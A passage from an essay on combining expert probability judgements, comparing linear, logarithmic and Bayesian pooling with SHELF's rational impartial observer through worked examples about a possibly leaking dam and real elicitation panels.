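Suppose instead that one expert read the log and the other found cloudy water in a drain, and that the two findings are independent given the state of the dam. Someone who already knew whether the dam was leaking would then learn nothing about one finding from the other. The factors therefore multiply, giving odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 0.94.

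The engineers' evidence might also partly overlap. Suppose both read an old inspection report that doubles the odds, and then each found separate evidence, one in the log and the other in the drain, that doubles them again. Each engineer alone still reaches odds of 4 to 1. Their combined evidence doubles the odds three times, to 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89.

The engineers' starting probability also matters. If both had begun at 0.9 and independently found reasons to doubt that the dam was leaking, their combined evidence would bring the probability of a leak down to 0.64. So the same two answers can justify anything from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on facts the answers don't contain.

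Dietrich and List use a similar argument against the rule that a pool should repeat a unanimous opinion. If every member of a climate panel has used private information to move from a much lower prior to 0.9, the panel has grounds for a probability above 0.9. For such cases they propose a multiplicative pool, which multiplies the experts' probabilities and corrects for their shared prior. It gives 0.94 for the two engineers, which would be wrong if they had read the same log. If the experts' information partly overlaps, the formula is more complicated and the analyst must be told what each expert knew. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* also considers experts who share a prior but saw different data, and the best pool depends on whether their data are conditionally independent.

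An analyst who can't find out how much evidence the experts share might estimate the usual amount from past forecasts. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post, describes an estimator that takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and moves it further from even odds by a factor fitted to data. If the factor multiplies the logarithm of the odds, the engineers' combined probability is 0.8 with a factor of 1, 0.89 with 1.5 and 0.94 with 2. The post reports best-fitting values between about 1.2 and 3.9, so forecasters often seem to hold separate evidence or to be too cautious. The correction is sensible for someone with hundreds of similar questions, but applying it to one dam assumes that these two engineers share about as much evidence as forecasters usually do.

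A discussion can do better because the facilitator asks both engineers for their reasons. If both mention the pressure log, the observer's probability should stay near 0.8. If one mentions the log and the other mentions the drain, the observer's probability should be well above 0.8, and the engineers should probably raise theirs too.

In that case the observer is more confident than either engineer was beforehand. SHELF's advice that the observer sees merit in everyone's opinion could mislead a panel here, if the experts take it to mean that the observer must end up between them. The facilitator also has to be careful with the hidden average that EFSA recommends for comparison, because a group that is much surer than the average may be showing groupthink or may have discovered that its members know different things.

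It is hard to say how often this matters. Wilson and colleagues argue that assuming independent judgements is always problematic when a protocol shares all the quantitative evidence with every expert beforehand. SHELF shares this evidence through its dossier, so engineers who have read a good dossier may be close to the case in which 0.8 is right. Discussion also reveals overlap only if people know where their beliefs came from. Two engineers who learned the same rule of thumb from the same teacher may cite it in different words and never notice that it is one piece of evidence.

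### Losing an independence that everybody accepts

Averages also cause problems when there is more than one event. Suppose an optimist gives a 0.9 probability that a tunnel will open on time and a 0.9 probability that an unrelated drug will win approval. A pessimist gives 0.1 to each. Both consider the events independent, so the optimist's probability that both happen is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the pessimist's is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

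The linear pool gives each event a probability of 0.5. The pooled probability that both occur is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the events were independent in the pool. Under the pooled distribution, learning that the tunnel had opened on time would therefore raise the probability of the drug's approval from 0.5 to 0.82, although neither expert sees any connection between the two events.

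The linear pool is exactly what somebody should believe if they are sure that either the optimist or the pessimist is right about everything but have no idea which. For this person, the tunnel opening on time is good evidence that the optimist is right, so it is reasonable for them to become more optimistic about the drug too.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) gives an example in which a bettor can lose money by averaging distributions. A coin has a fixed chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.5, and its tosses are independent. Averaging the distributions for the two extremes gives a probability of 0.13 to two heads and 0.17 to heads followed by tails. A bettor who accepts these odds should be willing to pay $13 for a ticket worth $100 if both tosses are heads, and to sell for $25.50 a ticket that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. If the coin's chance of heads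 is exactly 0.1 or exactly 0.5, the bettor breaks even on average. Anywhere in between, the bettor loses on average, and at 0.3 the average loss is $10 for each pair of tosses. So the linear pool suits a person who thinks that one of the experts is exactly right, but a person who thinks the truth may lie between them can lose money by betting on it.

The logarithmic pool gives the tunnel and the drug the expected 0.25. Koliander and colleagues show that it keeps quantities independent when they are independent in every expert's distribution. But Dietrich and List note that neither pool preserves every independence the experts agree on unless it copies one expert, and they doubt that a pool should. Two events can be independent in everyone's distribution by numerical coincidence. They think only independence that comes from the causal structure of the world is worth preserving, and a formula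 that uses only probabilities cannot identify it.

In practice, analysts often pool each quantity separately and then multiply the results, which gives 0.25 even with the linear pool, whereas pooling the experts' joint distributions gives 0.41. An analyst can't tell from the experts' answers which method to use.

In SHELF, the experts decide whether the observer would judge the quantities independent. The example shows that the observer may not, even when every expert does. This may apply to the 2035 workshop, where the experts had the observer treat the three age groups as independent. If the same experts were pessimistic about every age group, an observer who was unsure whom to trust should have seen a link, because a large rise among the over-85s would have been a reason to take the pessimists more seriously about the other groups. This matters for a forecast of total demand, because an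 extreme total is more likely when large rises tend to occur together.

### What a formula has in its favour

Pooling still has the advantage that a formula gives the same result whoever runs it. Hartley points out that analysts can repeat and test a mathematical method using old judgements, whereas nobody can reproduce the result of a group discussion without holding the workshop again. A reader who suspects that one expert has distorted a pool can remove that expert and recalculate in seconds, but could not find out what the 2035 group would have said without Expert F.

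A pool also needs no fictional person if the analyst presents it as a summary of what the experts think. Koliander and colleagues prove that the linear pool has the smallest weighted average distance from the experts' distributions, which gives it a clear meaning as a description of the panel. Distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of, roughly, how badly one distribution would serve somebody whose beliefs match another. Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be defended as a fair procedure, but not as the best use of the evidence.

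Wilson and colleagues ask for a clear reason before anyone adopts a pool as their own belief, and the examples also suggest when a reader might have one. The linear pool is right for a reader who believes that one of the experts has the correct distribution, and who thinks the probability that it is any given expert equals that expert's weight. If the experts' accounts of the world are incompatible, this pool may have two humps with little between them. The logarithmic pool is a reasonable choice when the experts have the same evidence and differ only in how they read it, because external Bayesianity is then a sensible requirement. A reader who started with a strong opinion would have less reason to adopt either pool.

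The rational impartial observer should agree with a pool of the experts' distributions if the dossier contained all the relevant evidence, the discussion uncovered no mistakes or private information, and no expert's argument was better than another's. The observer then has only several competent readings of the same material, and an equally weighted average of them is hard to improve on. The experts would still have to specify which kind of average, which depends on whether the observer thinks one reading is correct or each is partly right. The panel could have calculated this average without the discussion, but could not have known beforehand that the discussion would add nothing.

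### Whether the observer escapes the impossibility results

The theorems of McConway and Genest apply to fixed formulas that turn the experts' distributions into another distribution. The observer's distribution doesn't come from such a formula. If two panels of engineers both say 0.8, the observer can rightly believe 0.8 after listening to one panel and 0.94 after listening to the other. So the theorems do not show that the observer must be inconsistent.

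According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley, and also Genest and James Zidek, defended pooling by arguing that a pooled distribution is not an individual's belief and so need not behave like one. SHELF's developers can't use this argument, because they say that the distribution does belong to an individual, though a notional one, and this observer has to behave like a rational person.

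The observer's probability that the pump is faulty must therefore equal the probability of a motor fault plus that of a worn seal, however the facilitator divides up the question. If an alarm sounds after the workshop, the observer should hold the same belief as if the experts had heard it beforehand, provided the observer knows that the experts' new probabilities all reflect the same alarm. These requirements keep what was attractive about the two conditions without making the observer follow a fixed formula.

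A rational observer should sometimes break the marginalisation rule, which requires the pooled opinion on a question to depend only on the experts' opinions on that question. Kyburg and Pittarelli imagine a Mr X who wants to know whether former president Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California and phones two professors of political science. To screen out eccentrics, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. One professor gives New Jersey 85% and is certain that Nixon is human. The other gives New Jersey 90% and is certain that he is an extraterrestrial. Someone who saw only the answers about New Jersey would probably weight them equally, while someone who saw all the answers would ignore the second professor. This breaks the rule, because the pooled opinion about where Nixon lives then depends on the answers to the other question. An observer at a workshop can likewise give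 an expert less weight on one question because of a wild answer to another.

The escape therefore seems genuine, but it has a drawback. Dietrich and List briefly discuss a hypothetical Bayesian observer who treats the experts' opinions as data. To work out what this observer should conclude, one needs a prior and, for each way the world might be, a probability for every set of opinions the experts might have stated. They say it is unclear where such a rich model could come from or how a group could agree on it. SHELF's experts do without the model, which spares everyone from defending an implausible one but also means that the reasoning can't be inspected.

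A real panel may also fail to describe a consistent observer. An analyst knows in advance which condition a pool will break, but someone has to check a panel's answers for inconsistencies. A facilitator could, for example, ask how likely the observer would think a faulty pump was if the alarm sounded, and compare the answer with Bayes' theorem. If the group has said that the observer gives a 40% probability to a faulty pump, and agrees that the alarm is four times as likely to sound when the pump is faulty as when it is working, the answer should be about 73%. An answer of 50% would mean that the group has not yet described a rational observer.

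Escaping the impossibility results also depends on the experts using what they heard. If they look only at each other's numbers and settle on something in the middle, they are pooling by eye. If they did this the same way every time, they would be following an unwritten formula, and the impossibility results would apply to it as to any other.

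## The observer's distribution compared with a decision maker's own posterior

A real decision maker can supply the prior that Dietrich and List's hypothetical Bayesian observer lacked. Suppose the owner of the old dam has consulted the two engineers, who each put the probability of a leak at 0.8. Before consulting them, the owner put it at 0.1, because the dam has stood for ninety years and there have been false alarms.

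### The experts' statements as data

In the 1970s, decision analysts and statisticians worked out how someone in the owner's position should respond. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the work as the first theory of consulting experts to be wholly consistent with the subjective view of probability. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of the field, credits Morris with the distinction behind it. To the expert, a stated probability expresses what the expert knows. To the decision maker it is a piece of information, much like a reading on a gauge, and the decision maker can apply Bayes' theorem to it:

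p(θ | statements) ∝ p(θ) × p(statements | θ).

Here θ is the unknown quantity, and ∝ means that the values on the right still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. The left side is the decision maker's posterior. The first factor on the right is the decision maker's prior, and the second is the likelihood, the probability that the experts would say what they did if θ were the true value.

For the prior, the owner has to state an opinion about the dam before hearing the engineers. The likelihood requires much more, including judgments about the engineers that few dam owners have ever made. The owner has to imagine that the dam is leaking and judge how probable it is that the first engineer would say 0.8, as opposed to 0.6 or 0.95, then imagine that the dam is sound and do the same. The owner also has to consider both engineers' answers together, because the first may make the second more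 predictable.

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, divide the likelihood into two easier judgements. An investigator first considers what the expert, if perfectly consistent, would believe in the case where the event will happen and in the case where it won't. They then consider how much the expert's stated figure might differ from that belief, since people are bad at putting numbers on what they think.

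Their numerical example can be applied to a weather forecaster. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero at a probability of one half. The investigator starts from even odds and expects the forecaster's consistent log-odds to average 1 before a wet day and −1 before a dry one (probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27), with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The forecaster's stated log-odds also include an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The investigator should then multiply the stated log-odds by 1.6, so a forecast of 0.67 becomes 0.75 and a forecast of 0.82 becomes 0.92. In effect, the investigator has assumed that the forecaster is too cautious. If the investigator expected the stated log-odds to vary twice as widely, the 0.67 would become 0.57 instead.

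Lindley and colleagues concede that people may find these judgements very difficult. *Combining Expert Judgments*, which Morris published in 1977, offers a short cut. For a single calibrated expert, the decision maker multiplies the expert's probabilities by their own and rescales, and Morris obtains a multiplicative rule for several experts too. If the engineers started from even odds and have separate evidence, multiplication gives the owner

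(0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64.

An observer who starts from even odds ends at a probability of 0.94. The engineers' evidence multiplies the odds by 16 in both cases, and only the starting odds differ.

The owner's conclusion depends heavily on where the engineers themselves started. In Koliander and colleagues' version, everyone shares a prior. The decision maker divides each expert's posterior by it to recover the expert's evidence, multiplies the evidence together and then applies the prior once. The engineers in the example started from even odds, so the division changed nothing and plain multiplication worked. But suppose the owner's doubts came from a reassuring survey, and the engineers had read it and also begun at 0.1. To get from there to 0.8, each engineer must have found evidence that multiplies the odds by 36, and the owner should end up above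 0.99. An owner who still arrived at 0.64 would be counting the survey three times, once in their own prior and once in each engineer's answer.

*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* makes a general objection of this kind to Morris's rule, which gives the decision maker no way to allow for dependence between their own opinion and the expert's. Correcting for this dependence properly requires the work that the rule was supposed to avoid. French raised a related difficulty with Lindley and colleagues in 1977. If an expert has usually agreed with the investigator, what the investigator expects the expert to say will depend on the investigator's own opinion. Lindley and colleagues suggest that shared data might explain such agreement.

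### Why the owner and the observer can disagree

The owner can believe 0.64 while the panel publishes 0.94, and neither has to be wrong. Part of the gap arises because the owner starts from their own prior, while the panel chooses one for the observer, often without stating it.

The two distributions also rely on different people to judge the engineers. The owner judges them as an outsider, and may remember that one of them recommended expensive, needless work on a neighbour's dam. When the engineers speak for the observer, they judge themselves, and they know whether they both read the same pressure log.

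The owner may also have information that never reached the workshop. Perhaps a contractor was digging beside the drain last week, which would fully explain the cloudy water. The second engineer's evidence then carries no weight, and the owner should end at 0.31. An observer who knew about the digging would end at 0.8. The owner could add this information to the dossier, but a client may have commercial or legal reasons to withhold it.

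The stakes should not affect the owner's probability or the observer's. Bayesian decision analysis represents how much the outcomes matter separately, as utilities. An owner with a town below the dam should act on a smaller chance of a leak, but shouldn't believe a leak is more likely because the town is there. If strengthening the dam would prevent all the damage and cost a tenth as much as the damage from an untreated leak, strengthening is worthwhile whenever the probability of a leak is above 0.1. The owner's 0.64 and the observer's 0.94 then lead to the same decision. The decisions would differ only if the work cost between 64% and 94% of the damage.

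Real people don't keep beliefs and interests so separate. An owner who can't afford the work has a motive to believe that engineers are alarmist, and may have had that motive when settling on 0.1. The observer doesn't have to pay for the work, so the owner has good reason to look at the observer's figure even if they don't adopt it.

### A model that groups experts by their reasons

Bayesian reconciliation has been respected for fifty years but hardly used. Hartley and French (2018), in *Elicitation and Calibration*, noted that the few published procedures for running an elicitation did not include a full Bayesian model leading to a decision maker's posterior. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, attribute the method's limited use to the difficulty of specifying the likelihood and an excessive sensitivity to the inputs. Early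 models also tended to treat experts as interchangeable and ignored their biases, which made the posteriors far too narrow. For example, if ten engineers each give an event a probability of 0.8, and a decision maker who starts at even odds wrongly treats their evidence as independent, the posterior odds are more than a million to one.

Wilson and colleagues propose a model that avoids this, for use with the probabilistic Delphi method. The analyst groups the experts by the reasons they gave. In the model, each expert's median varies around a centre for their group, the group centres vary around an overall centre, and the decision maker has a prior for the overall centre. The model treats the gaps between each expert's median and their upper and lower values the same way, but on a logarithmic scale so that they can't become negative. A computer then estimates the overall centre and gaps from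 the experts' answers, and draws values from curves fitted to those estimates.

Experts in the same group partly repeat one another, so the model gives a large group less weight than an ordinary average would. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers, modelled on a real workshop, for the probability that a pump will fail in a flash flood. Eight experts who reason one way give probabilities between 0.33 and 0.49, and two who reason another way give 0.09 and 0.11. The model gives 0.30, which lies between the ordinary average of 0.35 and the 0.26 obtained by averaging the two groups' averages.

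This takes account of O'Hagan's warning about repeated arguments, but the model uses the reasons only for sorting. Suppose the two optimists knew that the pump had a waterproof casing. The other eight could read this between Delphi rounds and change their answers, but if they didn't, the model would still give about 0.30. It would give the same probability if the optimists had misread the flood map. A panel speaking for the observer could discuss the casing or the map and adjust the observer's probability.

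Wilson and colleagues first tested the model on 11 questions with known answers from a study of erosion in dams. They used the log score, here the average logarithm of the probability density that a distribution gives to the true values. Higher scores are better, and a distribution that almost rules out the truth scores very low. The 11 experts scored between −8.14 and −2.78. An equally weighted average of their distributions scored −1.70, and the model scored −0.68. All the experts were overconfident, and the model tended to produce much wider intervals, which presumably explains most of its success.

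The larger test used 45 studies from a database at Delft University of Technology, in fields as different as banking and volcanoes. Wilson and colleagues calculated the probability that the model has a higher mean log score than each alternative:

| Alternative | Probability that the model scores higher on average |
|---|---|
| A randomly chosen expert | 0.9999 |
| An equally weighted average | 0.9990 |
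| Cooke's classical method | 0.6607 |

These figures give the chance that the model is better, not how much better it is. The first two are about as convincing as 45 studies could make them. The third amounts to odds of about two to one, so the model and Cooke's method may be equally accurate. The model would still be useful in that case, because it doesn't need the test questions that Cooke's method uses to weight experts, which take up a lot of the experts' time.

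Wilson and colleagues did not group the experts in the 45 studies, so they reasonably call the comparison conservative. The paper therefore doesn't test whether grouping experts by their reasons makes the result more accurate. The dam study grouped its experts by type of job because their reasons weren't available, and the pump example had no true answer to score against. The tests also didn't include SHELF's observer.

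### Who owns the reconciled distribution

Besides accuracy, Wilson and colleagues wanted the final distribution to belong to someone. They had complained that the usual protocols yield nobody's distribution, so they make it the decision maker's. That works for the owner of the dam, but often no decision maker knows enough to state a prior. In that case they suggest spreading the prior evenly over the range of values the experts consider plausible, as they did in the dam study. Nobody held that prior, so the posterior belongs to someone as fictional as SHELF's observer. The advantage over SHELF is that everybody can see the prior and change it.

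It is also unclear what the posterior is a belief about. Wilson and colleagues interpret the model as learning an underlying distribution that represents the population of experts. An advantage is that the decision maker's uncertainty doesn't fall to zero as they consult more experts. But if two engineers say 0.8 on separate evidence, an observer should reach 0.94, while a model of this kind stays near 0.8 because it estimates what such engineers generally believe instead of combining their evidence. This is fine when all the experts have read the same dossier and know nothing else. Otherwise, the owner learns what engineers believe about the dam but still has to form their own belief about it.

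### The observer as a Bayesian with no working shown

Hartley and French write that a decision maker is sometimes close enough to the study to provide a prior. In another situation, which they call very common, more remote users want to know what a "rational scientist" would believe given the experts' statements. Hartley and French recommend that this scientist's prior contain as little information as possible. The rational scientist closely resembles the rational impartial observer, except that an analyst writes down the scientist's prior and likelihood.

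For a single event, describing the observer as another Bayesian decision maker, with an unstated prior and likelihood, is true but tells us almost nothing, because any probability between 0 and 1 follows from some prior and some likelihood. The 2035 group's figure of 0.2, for example, could come from a prior of 0.05 and evidence that multiplies the odds by 4.75, or from a prior of 0.4 and evidence that lowers the odds.

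The claim becomes more informative if the facilitator also asks what the observer would have believed before anyone spoke and after hearing only part of the discussion. Suppose the panel answers 0.5 before anyone spoke, 0.8 after the first engineer and 0.85 after the second. Then the first engineer's evidence multiplied the odds by 4 and the second's by only about 1.4. The panel apparently thinks the second engineer mostly repeated the first, and the facilitator can ask whether that is so.

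The observer also has different data from the decision maker in Morris's theory. That decision maker receives only the engineer's probability, 0.8, and has to model the engineer to interpret it. The observer also hears about the cloudy water and can ask how much more often it appears below leaking dams than below sound ones, which is a question about dams rather than the engineer. The observer needs to model an expert only for the part of the opinion that the expert can't explain, such as expert B's feel for how patients decline.

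Hartley and French mention a proposal that takes this further. The experts would pool their information and agree on a single body of evidence, and an analyst would then apply Bayes' theorem to it item by item. This would make the observer's reasoning visible, but it would probably take much longer than a SHELF workshop, and it isn't obvious how it would include B's unexplained intuition.

### Experts who judge their own reliability

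*Learning from Experts* treats the likelihood as the decision maker's measure of an expert's credibility. A decision maker who thinks the expert is incompetent will hardly move from the prior. In SHELF, the experts themselves judge how credible they are.

Lindley and colleagues allow something similar for one person. Their investigator can be an outsider or a part of the person giving the probabilities, a part that steps back and reconciles that person's inconsistent answers. They anticipate the objection that someone who can be consistent at the second stage should have been consistent at the first. They reply that the analysis has to assume consistency somewhere, and that a fallible person may well achieve it in a more reflective mood with pencil and paper. In SHELF, a whole panel is asked to step back in this way, and the observer gives the experts a reason to do so.

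The panel is well placed to judge arguments and how much its members' evidence overlaps. The two engineers could find out how much evidence they share by talking for five minutes, while an owner might spend weeks trying to estimate it. The panel is less well placed to judge its own reliability. All 11 experts in the dam study were overconfident, and the truth usually lay outside the main part of their distributions. A panel like that would probably trust itself too much if it spoke for the observer without having seen its results on test questions.

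An outside analyst with records of experts' past answers can correct for overconfidence. Hartley and French build on a method by Robert Clemen and Kenneth Lichtendahl that widens an overconfident expert's interval on each side of the median. If B's past intervals should have been twice as wide, B's quartiles of 10% and 12%, around a median of 11%, become 9% and 13%. Hartley and French note a dispute about whether this is proper, because changing the figures may make experts less accountable for what they said, while leaving the figures alone may mean ignoring useful information the analyst has. SHELF's panel could make the same correction for the observer, but only by discussing B's record in front of B, which most panels would find awkward.

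Experts may also want a particular answer. In the paper for the Royal Statistical Society, French says that scientists rarely build a study's prior from their own team's views, because hope for an impressive result could outweigh the evidence. French would have the statistician chair the team's discussions, partly because the statistician's career depends less on the outcome. SHELF's outside facilitator serves the same purpose, but can challenge a shared hope only if it shows in the discussion.

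### When a decision maker can adopt the observer's distribution

Morris showed that a decision maker can treat a panel's joint knowledge as the statement of one calibrated expert. Under this approach, the owner in SHELF could take the observer's 0.94 as a single statement and combine it with a prior of 0.1, which again gives 0.64. A reader who started from even odds would get 0.94. Adopting the observer's figure therefore makes sense for someone who started from the same prior as the observer.

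A reader who started elsewhere can convert the figure if they know where the observer started:

reader's odds = observer's odds × (reader's prior odds / observer's prior odds).

For the owner this is 16 × (1/9), or odds of 16 to 9. The conversion assumes that the reader accepts the panel's view of how strong the evidence is, and that nothing that informed the reader's prior was also used in the workshop. If a panel published the observer's prior next to the observer's conclusion, every reader could do this calculation. That seems well worth the extra half hour, at least for yes-or-no questions.

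People are likely to count evidence twice when applying the assumption about the reader's prior. Suppose that the reassuring survey behind the owner's 0.1 was in the dossier, and that the panel started the observer at 0.1 because of it. The observer would then end at 0.64, and the owner should accept that figure. An owner who combined it with their own 0.1 would get 0.16, and might leave a leaking dam alone because they had counted the survey twice.

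A decision maker can also count the base rate twice when an expert has a good track record. Lindley and colleagues point out that an investigator who expects an event to happen in 80% of the cases where an expert says 0.8 should adopt the expert's 0.8. If an engineer earned that record on similar dams, it already reflects how rare leaks are, so an owner with no other information shouldn't lower the engineer's probability again for that reason.

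Double counting can also happen later. A drug company might use the observer's distribution as the prior in its analysis of a trial. If one of the experts had seen the trial's interim results and argued from them, the analysis would count those patients' data twice. Someone who combines the results of two workshops has a similar problem if both panels worked from the same published studies.

A decision maker can reasonably adopt the observer's distribution if they have no relevant information that the panel lacked, would have started from roughly the same prior, and trust the experts to weigh their own arguments. The prior matters less when there is a lot of evidence. If five engineers each had a separate finding that multiplied the odds by 4, the owner would reach a probability of 0.99 and the observer 0.999. Experts who share a dossier rarely have that much separate evidence, so the prior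 will matter in most workshops. A decision maker can also use the observer's probability without believing it if both probabilities lead to the same action, as they do when strengthening the dam is cheap.

### The right owner depends on the analysis

French argued in *Whose Judgement?* that the right person to ask depends on the type of analysis. Phillips (2024) responded in the same issue of *Decision Analysis* with *Comment on "Whose Judgement?"*, and French answered in *Reply to "Comment on 'Whose Judgement?'"*.

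The case for reconciliation is strongest in decision analysis, as with the dam, where the owner will choose what to do and bear the consequences of a mistake. A statistical analysis of an experiment is written for other scientists. French's Royal Statistical Society paper suggests priors that could suit them, such as one based on what the literature already accepts, one that approximates ignorance, or one that favors simpler explanations.

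The observer's distribution is probably best suited to risk analysis done for the public. If a food regulator used its own officials' prior, companies and consumer groups could both ask why they should share it, and each would be unlikely to accept the other's. An observer who favours nobody gives them a common starting point, as long as they can find out what the observer assumed.

French also notes that one model may combine several people's judgements. The calculation for the dam might use the engineers' probability of a leak, a hydrologist's distribution for the next large flood and the owner's estimate of what a closure would cost. The result is the owner's belief if the owner examines and accepts each input. If the owner only reads the result, it may not be anyone's belief, even if a SHELF panel produced the probability of a leak and its members all agreed on what the observer would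 think.

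## Whether the agreement is a hidden compromise

In the survival example, experts B and C still disagreed sharply about whether more than 20% of patients would survive, yet they agreed on a probability of 10% for the observer. A sceptic might say that they simply bargained, each starting with a number and meeting somewhere in between without changing their mind. If so, the 10% is a compromise presented as the belief of a rational impartial observer.

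A hidden compromise would be a serious defect because the resulting distribution would represent nobody's belief, which is O'Hagan's own objection to averages. It would also be worse than an average in one way, because the experts' weights would depend on who was senior, stubborn or tired, and readers could not recalculate the result.

But 10% can also be the experts' honest judgement about what the observer would believe. Bargaining could produce the same number, so we need to know how the experts reached it.

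### How bargaining can survive the change of question

Organisers can invite a compromise without meaning to. In EFSA's *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards by standard and/or alternative processing* (2021), a working group had to agree on 52 judgements about how well various treatments kill microorganisms in animal by-products. The organisers explained that the consensus was neither an average nor a compromise in which some experts defer to others, and they asked what a rational impartial observer would judge. But they then opened the discussion of each treatment by proposing a consensus based on an average (the mean of the experts' medians), which the experts could reject.

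Later EFSA groups seem to have handled this better. In *Assessment on the efficacy of methods 2 to 5 and method 7* (2023), the facilitator first asked the experts who deviated most to explain their judgements, then let everyone revise, and only then proposed a figure for the observer. In *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides* (2022), the facilitator asked about values where the experts' private curves differed most. That makes it hard for a group to avoid discussing its disagreement, though it can still compromise at each of those values.

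Fatigue makes a middle figure that everyone can accept more attractive. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, cite advice that 20 questions a day is a reasonable load, and they know of no study that measures what happens to the answers beyond that. SHELF groups usually assess far fewer quantities, but O'Hagan says in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that discussing just one can take hours, so these groups can tire too.

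Rank and personality can also determine the agreed number. O'Hagan adds that like-minded experts may dominate together even if none could alone, and he advises organisers not to invite anyone who would defer to another participant. Invoking the impartial observer probably doesn't help much here, because criticism phrased that way is arguably ruder. A junior doctor who won't tell a professor "I think you're wrong" is unlikely to say "an impartial person would find you unconvincing".

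Groupthink mostly affects the width of the consensus distribution. According to O'Hagan, groups tend to discuss only ideas that everyone will find broadly acceptable, so a possibility that one expert takes seriously and the others find far-fetched may go undiscussed. An observer who had read that expert's private judgement would still give the possibility some weight.

### The claim that agreement never fails

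O'Hagan accepts part of this objection. He says that if a facilitator forces experts into an artificial consensus, it is unclear what the resulting distribution means, because their opinions have not converged. But he replies that experts need not be forced, because they can agree on what the observer would believe while keeping their own views. He reports, with some surprise, that in his experience they have never failed to reach such agreement.

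Some of that success probably comes from how the experts are chosen, since O'Hagan prefers not to invite people with fixed opinions. This is a sensible way to run a workshop, but it means that his record comes from panels whose organisers had tried to exclude the people most likely to prevent agreement.

Other facilitators have seen the method fail. Dallow and colleagues report that in some of their sessions at GlaxoSmithKline (they don't say how many), the experts could not put aside their own beliefs, or had "fundamental and valid differences in opinions". This doesn't contradict O'Hagan, who was speaking only of his own workshops, but it shows that asking experts about the observer doesn't guarantee agreement.

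Hanea and colleagues mention that later descriptions of SHELF allow for a failure to agree by averaging the diverging opinions. An expert who expects the observer to side with the others therefore has a reason to refuse agreement, because the average would give their own opinion more weight.

If agreement really never failed, though, the reassuring explanation would be that experts who have heard the same arguments can see roughly what a fair listener would make of them. A less reassuring explanation is that the question allows almost any answer. O'Hagan asks what the observer "might reasonably believe", and B and C could perhaps have accepted 5% or 15% as readily as 10%. It is easy to concede when the number is not your own belief. So the feature that lets experts agree without giving up their views also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they have judged the same thing.

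Private records could distinguish these explanations. After the discussion, but before anyone proposes a figure, each expert would privately write down the probability they think the observer would give. If B writes 9% and C writes 11%, they have made nearly the same judgement and the group figure only settles a small difference. If B writes 2% and C writes 24%, and they agree on 10% twenty minutes later, they have probably bargained, unless the notes contain an argument that changed their minds. SHELF has no such step, although it would take only a few minutes. A stronger test would be to give the same dossier to a second panel and see whether it attributed a similar belief to the observer, but few clients would pay for two workshops.

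Some agreements clearly aren't compromises. Dallow and colleagues describe a session on a drug for a new use, in which the experts first had to judge how many patients would respond to the standard treatment. They split into three camps. It emerged in discussion that the two experts who expected a good response were thinking of patients who were new to treatment or had only reached its first stage, while two who expected a poor one were thinking of patients for whom the standard treatment had already failed. The facilitator pointed out that the trial was aimed at more severe cases, and the panel agreed on a curve. A compromise would have averaged the answers to two different questions. The observer may not have contributed much to the agreement, though, since it came mostly from clearing up the misunderstanding.

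### How group curves compare with the private ones

If a group only bargains, its figure should fall within the range of its members' private figures, probably near their average. A figure outside that range, given with a reason, suggests that the group did more than bargain. Few studies publish enough to make this comparison.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes three specialists preparing for a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, which might detect the disease six months earlier than the current test. They judged five probabilities needed to plan the trial and answered ten questions to which the researchers already knew the answers. Each specialist did this alone, then all three repeated it as a group using SHELF. The researchers compared the group's curves with an equally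 weighted average of the individual judgments and with Cooke's classical method, which weighted the specialists by their individual answers to the ten questions.

Several of the group's curves don't look like compromises. The group put more weight on low values than any of the three specialists had privately, both for the chance that the current test detects the disease at the first visit and for the chance that it does so six months later. The specialists had looked at published data on the current test and decided to be stricter about the upper limit. For two probabilities about the new test, a colleague persuaded those with lower estimates to raise them by explaining how varied the disease is, and the discussion is meant to allow such persuasion.

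The remaining probability, how often the new test would be positive in patients whom the current test never diagnoses, is more troubling. One specialist gave a vague curve centred on a half, another favoured lower values and the third favoured higher ones. Williams and colleagues call the group's curve a compromise between the three. It was also narrower than the average of the specialists' curves, which Williams and colleagues count as an advantage of SHELF. The narrowness seems wrong unless somebody produced a good argument, because an observer who had watched three specialists disagree this much should have been very unsure.

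The group's curves tended to be narrower than the averages on the test questions too, and their accuracy there is some indication of whether the narrowing was justified. A group that had talked itself into false confidence should do badly on the log score. On the version that Williams and colleagues use, where lower is better, the group scored 34.9, the classical method 36.3, the equally weighted average 37.3 and the best individual 40.2. This is evidence against severe groupthink, but it comes from only one group and ten questions. Much of the average's width came from one specialist, whose answers differed sharply on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people. If that specialist had misunderstood the scale, the discussion corrected the mistake and the narrower curves were an improvement.

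The group's medians also tended to miss the truth in the same direction as the average's, with a correlation of 0.83 between their errors, as would be expected if the group had averaged its members' views. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.86, with the errors of one specialist, whose median always lay between the other two. These correlations therefore do little to distinguish a group that averages from one that follows its most moderate member.

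This was a hard test for SHELF, because the researchers left out some of its protections. To save time, they had the group state medians and quartiles as the individuals had, an arrangement that O'Hagan says leads to haggling over medians. The specialists made their private judgements at home without a facilitator, and later said the extra explanation at the meeting had helped. All three had worked on the new test and two had helped write the trial's grant application, so they may have shared some hopes for it. It is also unclear how strictly they kept to the observer's point of view.

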